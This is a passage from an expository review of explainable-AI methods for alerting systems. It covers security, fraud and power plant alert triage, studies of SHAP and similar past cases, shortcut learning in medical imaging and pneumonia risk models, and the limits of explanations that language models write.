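Explanations are most useful for sensor faults because they narrow the search. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed five operators from a German power plant a dashboard for judging whether an anomaly was real. The underlying model is trained on normal readings and reconstructs the current ones. A large error means the readings are unusual, and a chart shows how much of the error comes from each sensor. The operators rated this chart the most helpful of the explanations because it would show them where to send a colleague to look. Someone still has to check on site, since a broken sensor and a clogged coal mill can both produce a large error. The operators were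 rating a demonstration on old data, so the study can't show whether they would have found faults faster.

A harmless event that looks like a dangerous one is much harder to recognise from an attribution, because the model responds to the same pattern in both cases and the attributions may be identical. In an example from Kalakoti and colleagues' alert data, computers infected by a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) look up the addresses of the servers that control it, but some security applications look up the same addresses for legitimate reasons. An explanation that points to the lookup is correct in both cases, so the analyst still has to find out which program made the lookup.

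An explanation of a single alert cannot show that the threshold is too low, because that depends on the outcomes of many alerts and on the harm done by misses and unnecessary responses. Changed conditions are also easier to see across many alerts, when the team notices that one input keeps raising the score but no event follows. Repeated errors can come from a flaw in what the model originally learned, and finding such a flaw usually requires testing the whole model.

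### How security analysts sort true alerts from false ones

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres, about how they judge alerts. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of the centre's alerts were false but said the team still had to look at them.

In many of these cases, the software had correctly detected something that had a legitimate purpose. One analyst called these alerts benign triggers, and the analysts distinguished them from false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened. For example, one set of rules detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The rules work as intended, but they produce many alerts because many companies run a lot of old Java. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the reported false positives to benign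 triggers. They argue that calling both kinds "false positives" makes the technology look more faulty than it is. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) uses a similar distinction in an experiment where 24 participants label simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives.

Analysts recognised benign triggers mainly from what they knew about the organisation. One team saw a surge of diagnostic messages on its network and eventually learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them or the networking team. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to an outside company, then found that the customer had just bought that company. Analysts elsewhere were puzzled that a customer's network went silent on Fridays until they considered which days it worked. Analysts also used network maps, records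 of what each machine was for, and lists of recent changes when they could get them, but some government customers kept their network diagrams secret from them.

An explanation can show an analyst which fact to look for, even when it does not contain that fact. One security team had a customer that sold a piece of furniture it called a drop table. Every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data from a database. The team could not switch the rule off, since a real attack might use the same words. An analyst who sees which words matched the rule needs only to know what the customer sells to recognize the false alert. With only a warning of a possible database attack, the analyst would have to search the traffic.

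The interviewees asked for better explanations. They complained of commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and kept the rule secret, and one said it was hard to respect an alert that came without a reason. Another wanted to see the content that had matched the rule and a few bytes after it. These comments strongly support showing operators the rule and the raw evidence, but they are weaker support for feature attributions, because the tools were mostly rule-based and their makers had chosen to hide the rules. Only two of the 20 survey participants used tools based on machine learning. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts, and most of the centres were in Europe.

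### Similar past cases at a Dutch bank

Banks face a similar problem with fraud. A model flags suspicious transactions, most of which may be legitimate, and an analyst must decide which to stop. A team that included a researcher from the Dutch bank Rabobank first tested whether attributions help people with this kind of task.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) used students in place of bank analysts. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged alerts from a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They saw each of ten alerts twice, first with the model's score and the person's details, then with SHAP values added. They correctly told true alerts from false ones 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test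 indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points.

A second experiment, with 57 participants and a model of school mathematics results, also found no significant difference, though its estimate was less precise. The explanations changed what people considered. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. But the participants had nothing like the tiltmeter's service record. They had only the inputs the model had already used, so an attribution could direct their attention to one of those inputs but gave them no new fact to check it against.

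In a companion paper, *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tried showing analysts similar past cases with known outcomes. Their display plots the new alert among the most similar past transactions. Closer points are more similar, and colours show which transactions were fraudulent. If most of the nearby transactions were legitimate, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert.

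This requires a measure of similarity. Two transactions that differ only in amount can still take different routes through the model if it first tests whether the amount exceeds $10,000. The team therefore also compared transactions by their SHAP values, counting two as similar when the same inputs moved their scores by similar amounts. Used this way, the SHAP values help to find relevant evidence without the analyst having to interpret them.

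The team first tested the display on simulated analysts, whose confidence c that an alert is true follows a simple formula:

$$c = \frac{\sum_j y_j / d_j}{\sum_j 1 / d_j}$$

Here d is the distance to past case j, and y is 1 if that case was fraudulent and 0 if not. Suppose the closest case, at distance 1, was legitimate, and two others, at distances 2 and 4, were fraudulent. A simple count gives a confidence of 67%. Weighting by closeness gives 0.75/1.75, or 43%, because the legitimate case is closest and so gets the most weight.

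The simulated analysts mostly ranked alerts better than the model's score did on three of four datasets, including the bank's real fraud data, but worse on the income data. Comparing cases by SHAP values usually worked best. On the fraud data, the analysts typically needed about 20 past cases to beat the model's score, so showing only the closest match may not be enough.

Four fraud analysts at Rabobank then tried the display and gave it an average usefulness rating of 5.64 out of 7. The team did not measure whether the display improved the analysts' decisions. Real analysts may not weigh the cases as the formula does, so the evidence is promising but indirect. The power plant operators saw a similar benefit in past cases, particularly when the logbook recorded what had caused the earlier anomaly.

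### Tests with professional analysts

Professionals might get more out of an attribution than students do, because they know more about their field and can look at more data. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three fraud analysts and real transactions from a large online retailer, about 15% of them fraudulent. The analysts saw addresses, purchases and account history, and could approve a transaction, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions.

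| What the analysts saw | Possible revenue lost to wrong decisions | Average time per transaction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 |

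The analysts worked faster with the score, but adding explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions. (TreeInterpreter is another attribution method, and the times include an allowance for cases passed to a senior colleague.) Lost revenue did not differ statistically significantly between the score alone and any of the three real explanations. Randomly chosen features did about as well as real attributions, which suggests that the content of the attributions contributed little. Yet the analysts felt sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

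These results come from only three people, who worked through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the times. But they are a useful check on an earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), which reported that explanations improved accuracy. In that experiment, half of the transactions were fraudulent and every error counted equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a realistic fraud rate and realistic costs, and found no such benefit.

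*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study of the company's own product, reports a more favourable result. The AI agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious and explains its verdicts. Analysts who used it were 77% more accurate than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono says that both the explanations and the order in which the agent arranged the emails made analysts more efficient. The analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious, but this does not show whether they would miss malicious emails that the agent had wrongly judged harmless.

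An analyst can often check an explanation of a phishing verdict against the email itself, for instance by looking at the address behind a link. This may be why the phishing explanations helped more than the fraud attributions, although the two studies differ in many other ways. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small part of the research on screening security alerts includes evidence from working centres, so generalising from either study would be unwise.

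The fraud results are less surprising given that an attribution shows why the score was high but not whether the event is real. In the volcano example, +2.5 for tilt multiplies the model's odds of an eruption by about twelve, whether magma or a technician moved the instrument. Past cases are better evidence about the event because their outcomes are known. If a high share of close matches were true alerts, that is some evidence that this one is true too.

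### Why the system missed an event

To find out why a system missed an event, a team needs the scores and inputs the system stored at the time, including those from periods without an alert. The team also needs a record of events that does not depend on the system. An eruption is hard to overlook, and cardholders dispute payments they did not make. A hospital can search its records for patients who later needed treatment for sepsis. But a network intruder who copies files and leaves may never appear in any record.

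When an event is missed, the team should first check whether the software raised an alert. In 2013, thieves stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, newly installed software had detected the malware, and a security centre in Bangalore had passed the alert to one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Changing the model would not have fixed that. Overloaded analysts also sometimes write rules that suppress whole classes of alerts before anyone sees them. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this creates blind spots attackers can exploit.

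If there was no alert, the stored score helps separate three kinds of miss. The figures below are for invented eruptions that the same model missed, with its baseline of −4.0 and alert threshold of 50%.

| Kind of miss | Tremor | Tilt | Gas | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just under the threshold | +1.5 | +2.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Missing data | +1.5 | 0.0 (no reading) | +0.2 | −2.3 | 9% |
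| Pattern the model never learned | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −3.8 | 2% |

An attribution is most informative when a missed event's score was just under the threshold. Here a low gas reading held the score down to 40%, and a scientist might remember that the wind was blowing the gas away from the sensor that day. The fix could be to add wind data or lower the threshold. Counting the quiet periods whose stored scores also reached 40% would show how many extra false alerts a lower threshold would bring. The Whakaari eruption that the system missed only at the higher threshold was a miss of this kind.

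An attribution can mislead when data are missing. If the tiltmeter is offline and the software fills the gap with a typical value, the tilt term may be 0.0, as it might be for an ordinary reading. The display should therefore mark the reading as missing. The right response is to restore the data or warn operators that the system is missing tilt data, not to change the threshold.

An explanation of a model cannot reveal an event that was missed because the model never received the data. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) explains that busy networks often examine only a sample of packets, the small units in which data travel, and can therefore miss very short connections entirely. If the software keeps one packet in 100 at random, a connection of five packets has a 95% chance of leaving no trace in the stored record.

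If the model never learned the pattern, the attribution shows only that nothing raised the score, not which warning sign the model missed. Specialists then have to search the raw records from before the event for anything unusual. If they find a sign, the team can add examples of it to the training data or compute a new feature from the readings. Otherwise, the event may have had no precursor that the existing sensors could detect, and the team may need different sensors.

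### What a team learns if it reviews only alerts

Teams often review alerts but not the periods without alerts. In the bank scenario that Weerts and colleagues simulated, for example, analysts inspect only the transactions that the model flags. A team that works this way learns about its false alerts but not its missed events, and may make the system worse while its own figures improve.

Suppose a system monitors 10,000 periods a year, of which 40 contain an event. It issues 100 alerts, 20 of them true, and misses the other 20 events. After studying the explanations of the 80 false alerts, the team writes a rule to suppress alerts that resemble most of these. The next year is otherwise identical, and the rule removes 40 false alerts and five true ones. As before, an unnecessary response counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, and operators respond to every alert.

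| | Before the rule | After the rule | Visible in a review of alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| False alerts | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| PPV | 20% | 27% | Yes |
| Missed events | 20 | 25 | No |
| Total loss | 260 | 265 | No |

The team sees half as many false alerts and a higher PPV. It might notice fewer true alerts, but could easily conclude that it had been a quieter year. The total loss has gone up slightly.

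Explanations can strengthen this bias. Explanations of false alerts identify inputs that pushed the score too high, so repairs based on them will tend to lower scores. Nobody sees matching explanations of missed events, which would identify inputs that held the score too low. The operators at the German power plant had a similar worry about their dashboard, which let them reject an anomaly. They feared that a colleague who habitually clicked "object" would train the system to stop showing real ones.

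People who work mainly with alerts may also find it hard to judge how much they are missing. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 participants agreed that their tools often produced false positives. Five agreed that the tools often missed events, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Participants may have used different tools, but we would expect neutral answers from people who rarely find out about misses.

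The retailer in the fraud experiment can discover some of the fraud among the 82% of transactions that its software approves automatically, because cardholders can dispute the charges. It is less likely to discover mistakes among the 3% that the software rejects automatically, since an honest customer may shop elsewhere.

Where no such record exists, a team can check a random sample of periods without an alert, though this takes a lot of work when events are rare. In the invented system, 20 missed events lie among 9,900 such periods, so checking 500 periods would find about one miss on average. Checking periods that scored just below the threshold would probably find more for the same effort, but it would leave out events whose pattern the model never learned, because their scores are similar to those of periods with no event.

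## Can explanations reveal that a model relies on the wrong signal?

A model can issue correct alerts for a bad reason. It may have learned to recognise something that merely accompanied the event in its training data, a pattern researchers call a shortcut. The model will then do well until the two stop occurring together. A team that reviews alerts one at a time may never notice the shortcut, because each correct alert looks like a success. To find it, someone has to examine many cases together and work out what the model has learned.

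### How a shortcut passes a test

Developers usually split one set of records at random, train the model on the larger part and measure its accuracy on the rest. This test shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases, but it can't reveal that the model relies on a coincidental signal, because a random split puts that signal in both parts.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the examples of skin-lesion models that relied on pen marks and models for collapsed lung that relied on chest drains. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so on an X-ray it is often a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis. Suppose a model did nothing except detect drains. With invented figures, its results might look like this:

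| | Held-back test images | Patients nobody has treated yet |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 100, of which 80 with a drain | 100, none with a drain |
| Other images | 900, of which 9 with a drain | 900, of which 9 with a drain |
| Hit rate | 80% | 0% |
| PPV | 90% | 0% |

A model that relied only on chest drains could pass its test and still miss every patient who needs an alert, because those patients don't have a drain yet. A real model would also use the lungs themselves, so its performance would fall less on patients without drains. In experiments on two large public collections of chest X-rays, excluding the images with drains lowered performance.

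### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1.)

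The team was also training a less accurate system that produced if-then rules. One rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team asked doctors about the rule. The doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died.

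Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 11% of other patients die. For asthmatic patients, the records contain only the 5% rate, so a model trained on them ranks these patients as safer than average. A hospital that follows the model may send them home, where their risk is 20%. The test records also contain only the 5% rate, so a model corrected to treat asthma as dangerous would score worse on the test than the uncorrected one. Caruana (2022) also notes that such patterns improve test scores, in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He adds that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict patients' outcomes under their usual care. The asthma pattern reflects a real effect of treatment, so it is not a shortcut in the strict sense, but it is the wrong signal for deciding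 who should get that treatment.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It could have fixed the asthma problem in several ways, such as removing that input and retraining, but it could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, they might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because those women had received more intensive care. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because it could correct that pattern by changing one weight.

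The rule-based system found the asthma pattern in the data, and Caruana and colleagues infer that the neural networks had learned it too, though nobody found it in a network. The inference is reasonable, and it suggests an easy precaution. Even a team that intends to use an opaque model can train an interpretable one on the same data and ask specialists whether any of its patterns look absurd.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a newer kind of interpretable model, trained and tested on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has the form

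$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where g turns the predicted probability of death into log-odds and β₀ is a baseline. Each f_j is a curve showing how much one input adds to the risk or subtracts from it, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of inputs. The pneumonia model has 56 of these terms, and a doctor can look at a graph of every one. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the team could remove it by setting that term to zero or redrawing the graph.

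Other graphs were harder to judge. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, but they would investigate before editing those terms. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for a kidney-related blood test, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the model relies on doctors' judgement and would lose this signal if the hospital began to test everyone. Risk jumped at age 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and again at 86, which might be an accident of the data. Although the graphs show exactly what the model does, they can't show which patterns will hold in a new hospital.

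### COVID-19 and the margins of the X-ray

Nobody can read a rule directly off a neural network that classifies images, so researchers need a post-hoc explanation to learn which signals it uses. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated the kind of network that several teams had reported to be highly accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

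The researchers first put together training data like those the earlier teams had used. The 408 positive images came from a public collection compiled from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single hospital in the United States. A model could therefore get the right answer from any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side.

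The networks did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. The performance of simpler models also dropped. Some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs of the disease, but counting only those in whom a radiologist had seen such signs did not close the gap. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

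The team then made heatmaps with a method called expected gradients. The importance of pixel i in an X-ray x is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here x′ is a comparison image drawn from the negative training images, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The software blends x′ with the image being explained, in proportions set by α, and measures how sensitive the network's output f is to pixel i in each blend. It multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the two images at that pixel, then averages over many comparison images.

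Some of the heatmaps highlighted the lungs. But they often highlighted the left and right markers, as well as arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the collection of positive images. They also highlighted the edges of the image and the outline of the heart, where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues got similar results when they trained other networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

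To confirm that the markers mattered, the team edited X-rays by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can greatly change the output but not how often it does.

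This is strong evidence that explanations can identify a shortcut, but weaker evidence that they would have uncovered one nobody suspected. DeGrave and colleagues knew that the positive and negative images came from different places, and the Spanish X-rays had already exposed a problem. Averaging the images in each collection also shows the differences in markers and borders, without any model.

Outside data alone would not have revealed every shortcut either, because in both collections, positive and negative images differed in how the patients were positioned. A network that relied on this difference would keep some of its accuracy in Valencia without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They inferred this, without measuring it directly, from the half of the performance that was lost and from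 shortcuts that could explain part of the rest. The shortcuts shared by both collections are the best support for their argument that hospitals should not use such models without explanations.

Other researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that are each built to detect one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, the collection contains that shortcut. Differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to separate them in COVIDx, an early public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A heatmap is poorly suited to showing such a cue, because sharpness is a property of the whole image. However, somebody has to think of each possible shortcut before a detective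 can be built for it.

A year after the pandemic began, a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason and warns that adding data does not necessarily help. More images from the same two sources would repeat the coincidence.

### A small tree that imitates a security model

Network traffic is harder to inspect than an X-ray because nobody can see at a glance what a record means. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) proposes Trustee, a program that builds a small decision tree to imitate an opaque model. Jacobs and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME do not suit this purpose because they explain individual cases and can mislead people about the model as a whole.

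Trustee runs the opaque model on its training data and records the outputs. It trains a decision tree on a random sample of these, finds cases where the tree and the model differ, adds those cases to the tree's training data and repeats. After several rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, the one that best reproduces the model's outputs, and cuts it down to the few branches that cover the most cases. It repeats the whole process with other samples and chooses the tree that agrees most with the others, so the result is less likely to depend on one unusual sample.

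Suppose a team recorded all its attack traffic in a laboratory and all its ordinary traffic in an office. The tree might sort nearly every record by a value that depends only on the laboratory's equipment. An analyst who knows the equipment would see at once that the model had learned to recognise the laboratory. Jacobs and colleagues consider a tree that needs only a handful of inputs a strong sign of a shortcut, although it can also mean that the task was too easy to need machine learning. The team can investigate by removing the suspect input, retraining the model and extracting a new tree. Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published security models and report that it can expose both shortcuts and models that fail on unfamiliar data.

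Fidelity is easy to overstate when alerts are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 windows, the system issued about 509 alerts. A tree that never issued an alert would agree with that system about 95% of the time and explain none of its alerts. Jacobs and colleagues avoid this problem by using the F1 score, which combines the PPV and the hit rate. That tree's F1 score for alerts would be zero. But cutting a tree to its largest branches could still discard a rule that affects only a few unusual alerts. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that finding no sign of a shortcut does not prove that a model is sound.

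### Cues that never appear in the test data

A shortcut can also be dormant, with no example of its effect in the training or test data. Suppose a model for an industrial plant gives a weight of 5 to a signal that the backup pump is running, but the pump never ran during data collection. The signal is zero in every test case, so the model's outputs are the same as they would be without that weight. On an ordinary day the score might be −4 in log-odds, a probability of about 2%. The first time the pump runs, the score jumps to +1, or 73%, and operators get a false alert.

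Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that no measure calculated from the test cases, their outcomes and the model's outputs can distinguish two such models. This includes accuracy, calibration and AUC. They also show that the result holds approximately when a cue is very rare in the test data instead of absent. They conclude that certifying a model against this kind of failure requires evidence about how it produces its outputs. They acknowledge that their proof shows such a case is possible, not that it is common in real models.

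Some feature attributions would miss the model's reliance on the pump signal. In expected gradients, the signal's share includes the factor x_i − x′_i, which is zero if the pump was off both in the case being explained and in the comparison cases. SHAP would also give it a share of zero, and a decision tree fitted to the same records would not use the signal. To find the weight the model gives the signal, someone has to read it in the model or measure how the output would respond if the signal changed.

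Shakhovska and colleagues do the latter and compare the result with a reference profile, so the team must already know what a sound model looks like. An engineer who thought to check the backup pump could get the same answer by running the model on made-up readings with the pump switched on.

### Would a different model give a different heatmap?

A heatmap is evidence about a model only if a different model would produce a different heatmap. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, which erases what it has learned. Some kinds of heatmap barely changed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports that explanations of untrained models could still look reassuring. For example, a method that mostly traced outlines would neatly outline the lungs whatever the network had learned.

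Editing the X-rays by hand answers this objection for the COVID-19 models, because moving a marker changed the output regardless of how the heatmaps looked. Such edits are a good check on any attribution. If a chart attributes most of a score to one reading, changing that reading should change it.

In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal spurious correlations. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the study showed that they may not. Spurious correlations are hardest to detect when the user does not already suspect them. A hospital that buys a finished model is in this position, as were most clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

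Researchers can also test an explanation method on a problem where they already know the right attribution, as Mamalakis and colleagues have done with benchmarks for geoscience. A good result shows that the method can be faithful, but does not guarantee that it will be faithful to a different kind of model.

### When two methods give different reasons

Two explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. This does not always mean that one of them is wrong. Suppose a plant's alert score is simply the higher of two readings, a pressure index of 3.0 and a temperature index of 2.9, and that the software issues an alert above 2.5. If a missing reading counts as zero, three common approaches give these results:

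| Method | What it measures | Pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Change in the score per unit, for a very small change in the reading | 1 | 0 |
| Removal | Fall in the score without the reading | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Average contribution over both orders | 1.55 | 1.45 |

Removal, sensitivity and the Shapley value all give correct answers. An operator who suspects the temperature sensor wants to know whether the alert would stand without it. Removal shows that it would, because the score would still be 3.0. But removal also makes both readings look almost irrelevant, because each can substitute for the other. A developer who wanted to know whether the model used temperature at all could miss this with removal or sensitivity, but would find it with the Shapley value.

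Disagreement is more worrying when it comes from the calculation itself. Martens and colleagues give the example of approximate SHAP explanations, which can identify different inputs as important when rerun with another random seed. They also describe how an organisation could choose among valid explanations to suit itself. A bank might tell an applicant that a higher income would have secured a loan, without mentioning that being male would have too. Similarly, a vendor could choose the explanation method that attributes the least importance to a shortcut.

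A team looking for shortcuts in a model can reasonably use several explanation methods and test every suspicious input, even if only one method highlights it. An operator with a few minutes per alert doesn't have time for this, although a clinician can at least examine the patient.

### Rudin's argument and a reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. In a 2019 article that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she writes that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original. People who cannot follow the original cannot follow an exact copy either, so any explanation they can follow must leave something out or get something wrong, and they can't tell where from the explanation alone.

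The argument shows that an understandable explanation of an opaque model cannot be complete, but not how much is missing or whether it matters. An explanation could leave out hundreds of minor inputs and still identify the marker that drives a COVID-19 score. Hatherley and colleagues, setting out the critics' case, go further and write that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. That claim is too strong, because a team can measure faithfulness and choose a better method, as the test at Tallinn showed.

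Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations, arguing that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. The reasons human experts give often do not match how they reached a judgement, yet other people rely on those reasons. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that they know to be false. In a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Hatherley and colleagues also report that radiologists in the ETH Zurich study were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with predictions alone, a much smaller benefit than the factory workers got.

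These results refute the claim that unfaithful explanations are worthless. They do not show that such explanations reveal shortcuts, and Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations even on the assumption that they cannot reliably do so. A heatmap that leaves out a shortcut may still help a radiologist find a lesion, but the hospital cannot learn from it that the model may fail on next year's patients. The comparison with human experts does not solve this problem either. People trust a doctor's judgement partly because of the doctor's track record, but a model that relies on a shortcut can have an excellent track record until conditions change.

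Some of the evidence that Hatherley and colleagues review supports the critics. In a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, explanations that contained no real information about a recommendation produced about as much trust as genuine ones. If people trust a recommendation merely because it comes with an explanation, they will be slow to notice when the explanation leaves something out.

Hatherley and colleagues think explanations are insufficient on their own and recommend combining them with information about the system's reliability, its training data and its designers' choices. This information may be more useful than the explanation for finding shortcuts, since anyone told that all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another could have guessed the problem.

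### Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

Rudin's recommendation would have a serious drawback if interpretable models missed many more events. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, claim that people can nearly always find an accurate, interpretable model. They say that most methods perform about equally well in many fields, and that deep learning has a lasting advantage mainly in computer vision.

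The comparison by Caruana and colleagues supports them. It covers the pneumonia data and a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table shows each model's AUC.

| Model | Type | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves for single inputs | Interpretable | 0.854 | 0.780 |
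| Curves plus pairs of inputs | Interpretable | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | Opaque | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | Opaque | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best interpretable model came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on hospital returns. The table does not include a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on the same pneumonia data by about 0.02, which would make them about as accurate as the best interpretable model. The pneumonia test set contained only about 470 deaths if its patients died at the same rate as those in the full data, so some of the small differences could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that the team in the 1990s could have had an interpretable model without giving up accuracy, if the method had existed.

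The hospital-return model also stretches the meaning of "interpretable", because it has more than 4,000 terms and no one will study 4,000 graphs. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient and show the largest, though they concede that the top six are not a complete explanation. Unlike a SHAP chart, this display shows the actual terms that the model adds up, but a harmful pattern could still go unnoticed among the terms nobody reads.

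The case for interpretable models is weaker for images and network traffic. A curve showing how risk depends on one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. Jacobs and colleagues consider inherently interpretable models generally impractical for network security because the data are too complex. But their own method gives some reason to doubt this, because if a small tree reproduces nearly all of a model's decisions, a security centre could use the tree instead of the model. Whether it should depends on how many attacks the tree would miss, so the centre would have to compare the two on real outcomes as well as on how often they agree.

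Simple models can learn shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues tried a logistic regression on features extracted by a neural network, and it lost accuracy on outside data just as the full networks did. The rule-based system in the pneumonia project had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a rule that doctors could read and question before anyone used it on a patient.

When alerts are based on ordinary readings, such as blood tests or pump pressures, teams have good reason to try an interpretable model first and to ask anyone who proposes an opaque one to show that it detects more events. For images or raw traffic, an opaque model may be the only accurate option. The team will then have to check whether it relies on the wrong signal by testing it on outside data, editing its inputs and using several explanation methods.

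### Explanations written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to explain another system's output in prose. Prose suits operators who have no time for charts, but the language model may not have access to the calculation it describes. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) examined this arrangement in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*. They used a program that estimates demand on the German electricity grid every hour and raises or lowers generation. A language model received the program's previous estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, the forecast and the action taken, then wrote one sentence explaining the action.

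The language model never received the quantity that the program uses to rank possible actions, so it could not report why the program ranked one action above another. It could only construct a likely reason from the figures it had.

In one test, Raval and colleagues raised the readings by 600 megawatts for ten hours to imitate a faulty meter. The program's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts. Three language models wrote 30 explanations during those hours, and none mentioned a possible fault in the readings. One described an increase in generation as "a routine response" to rising demand, which was an accurate account of the incorrect figures the language model had received.

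The error was small, at about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and Raval and colleagues did not check whether a simple statistical test would have caught it. They therefore do not claim that language models generally miss bad data. Thirty explanations of the same ten hours are also too few to rule out an occasional warning.

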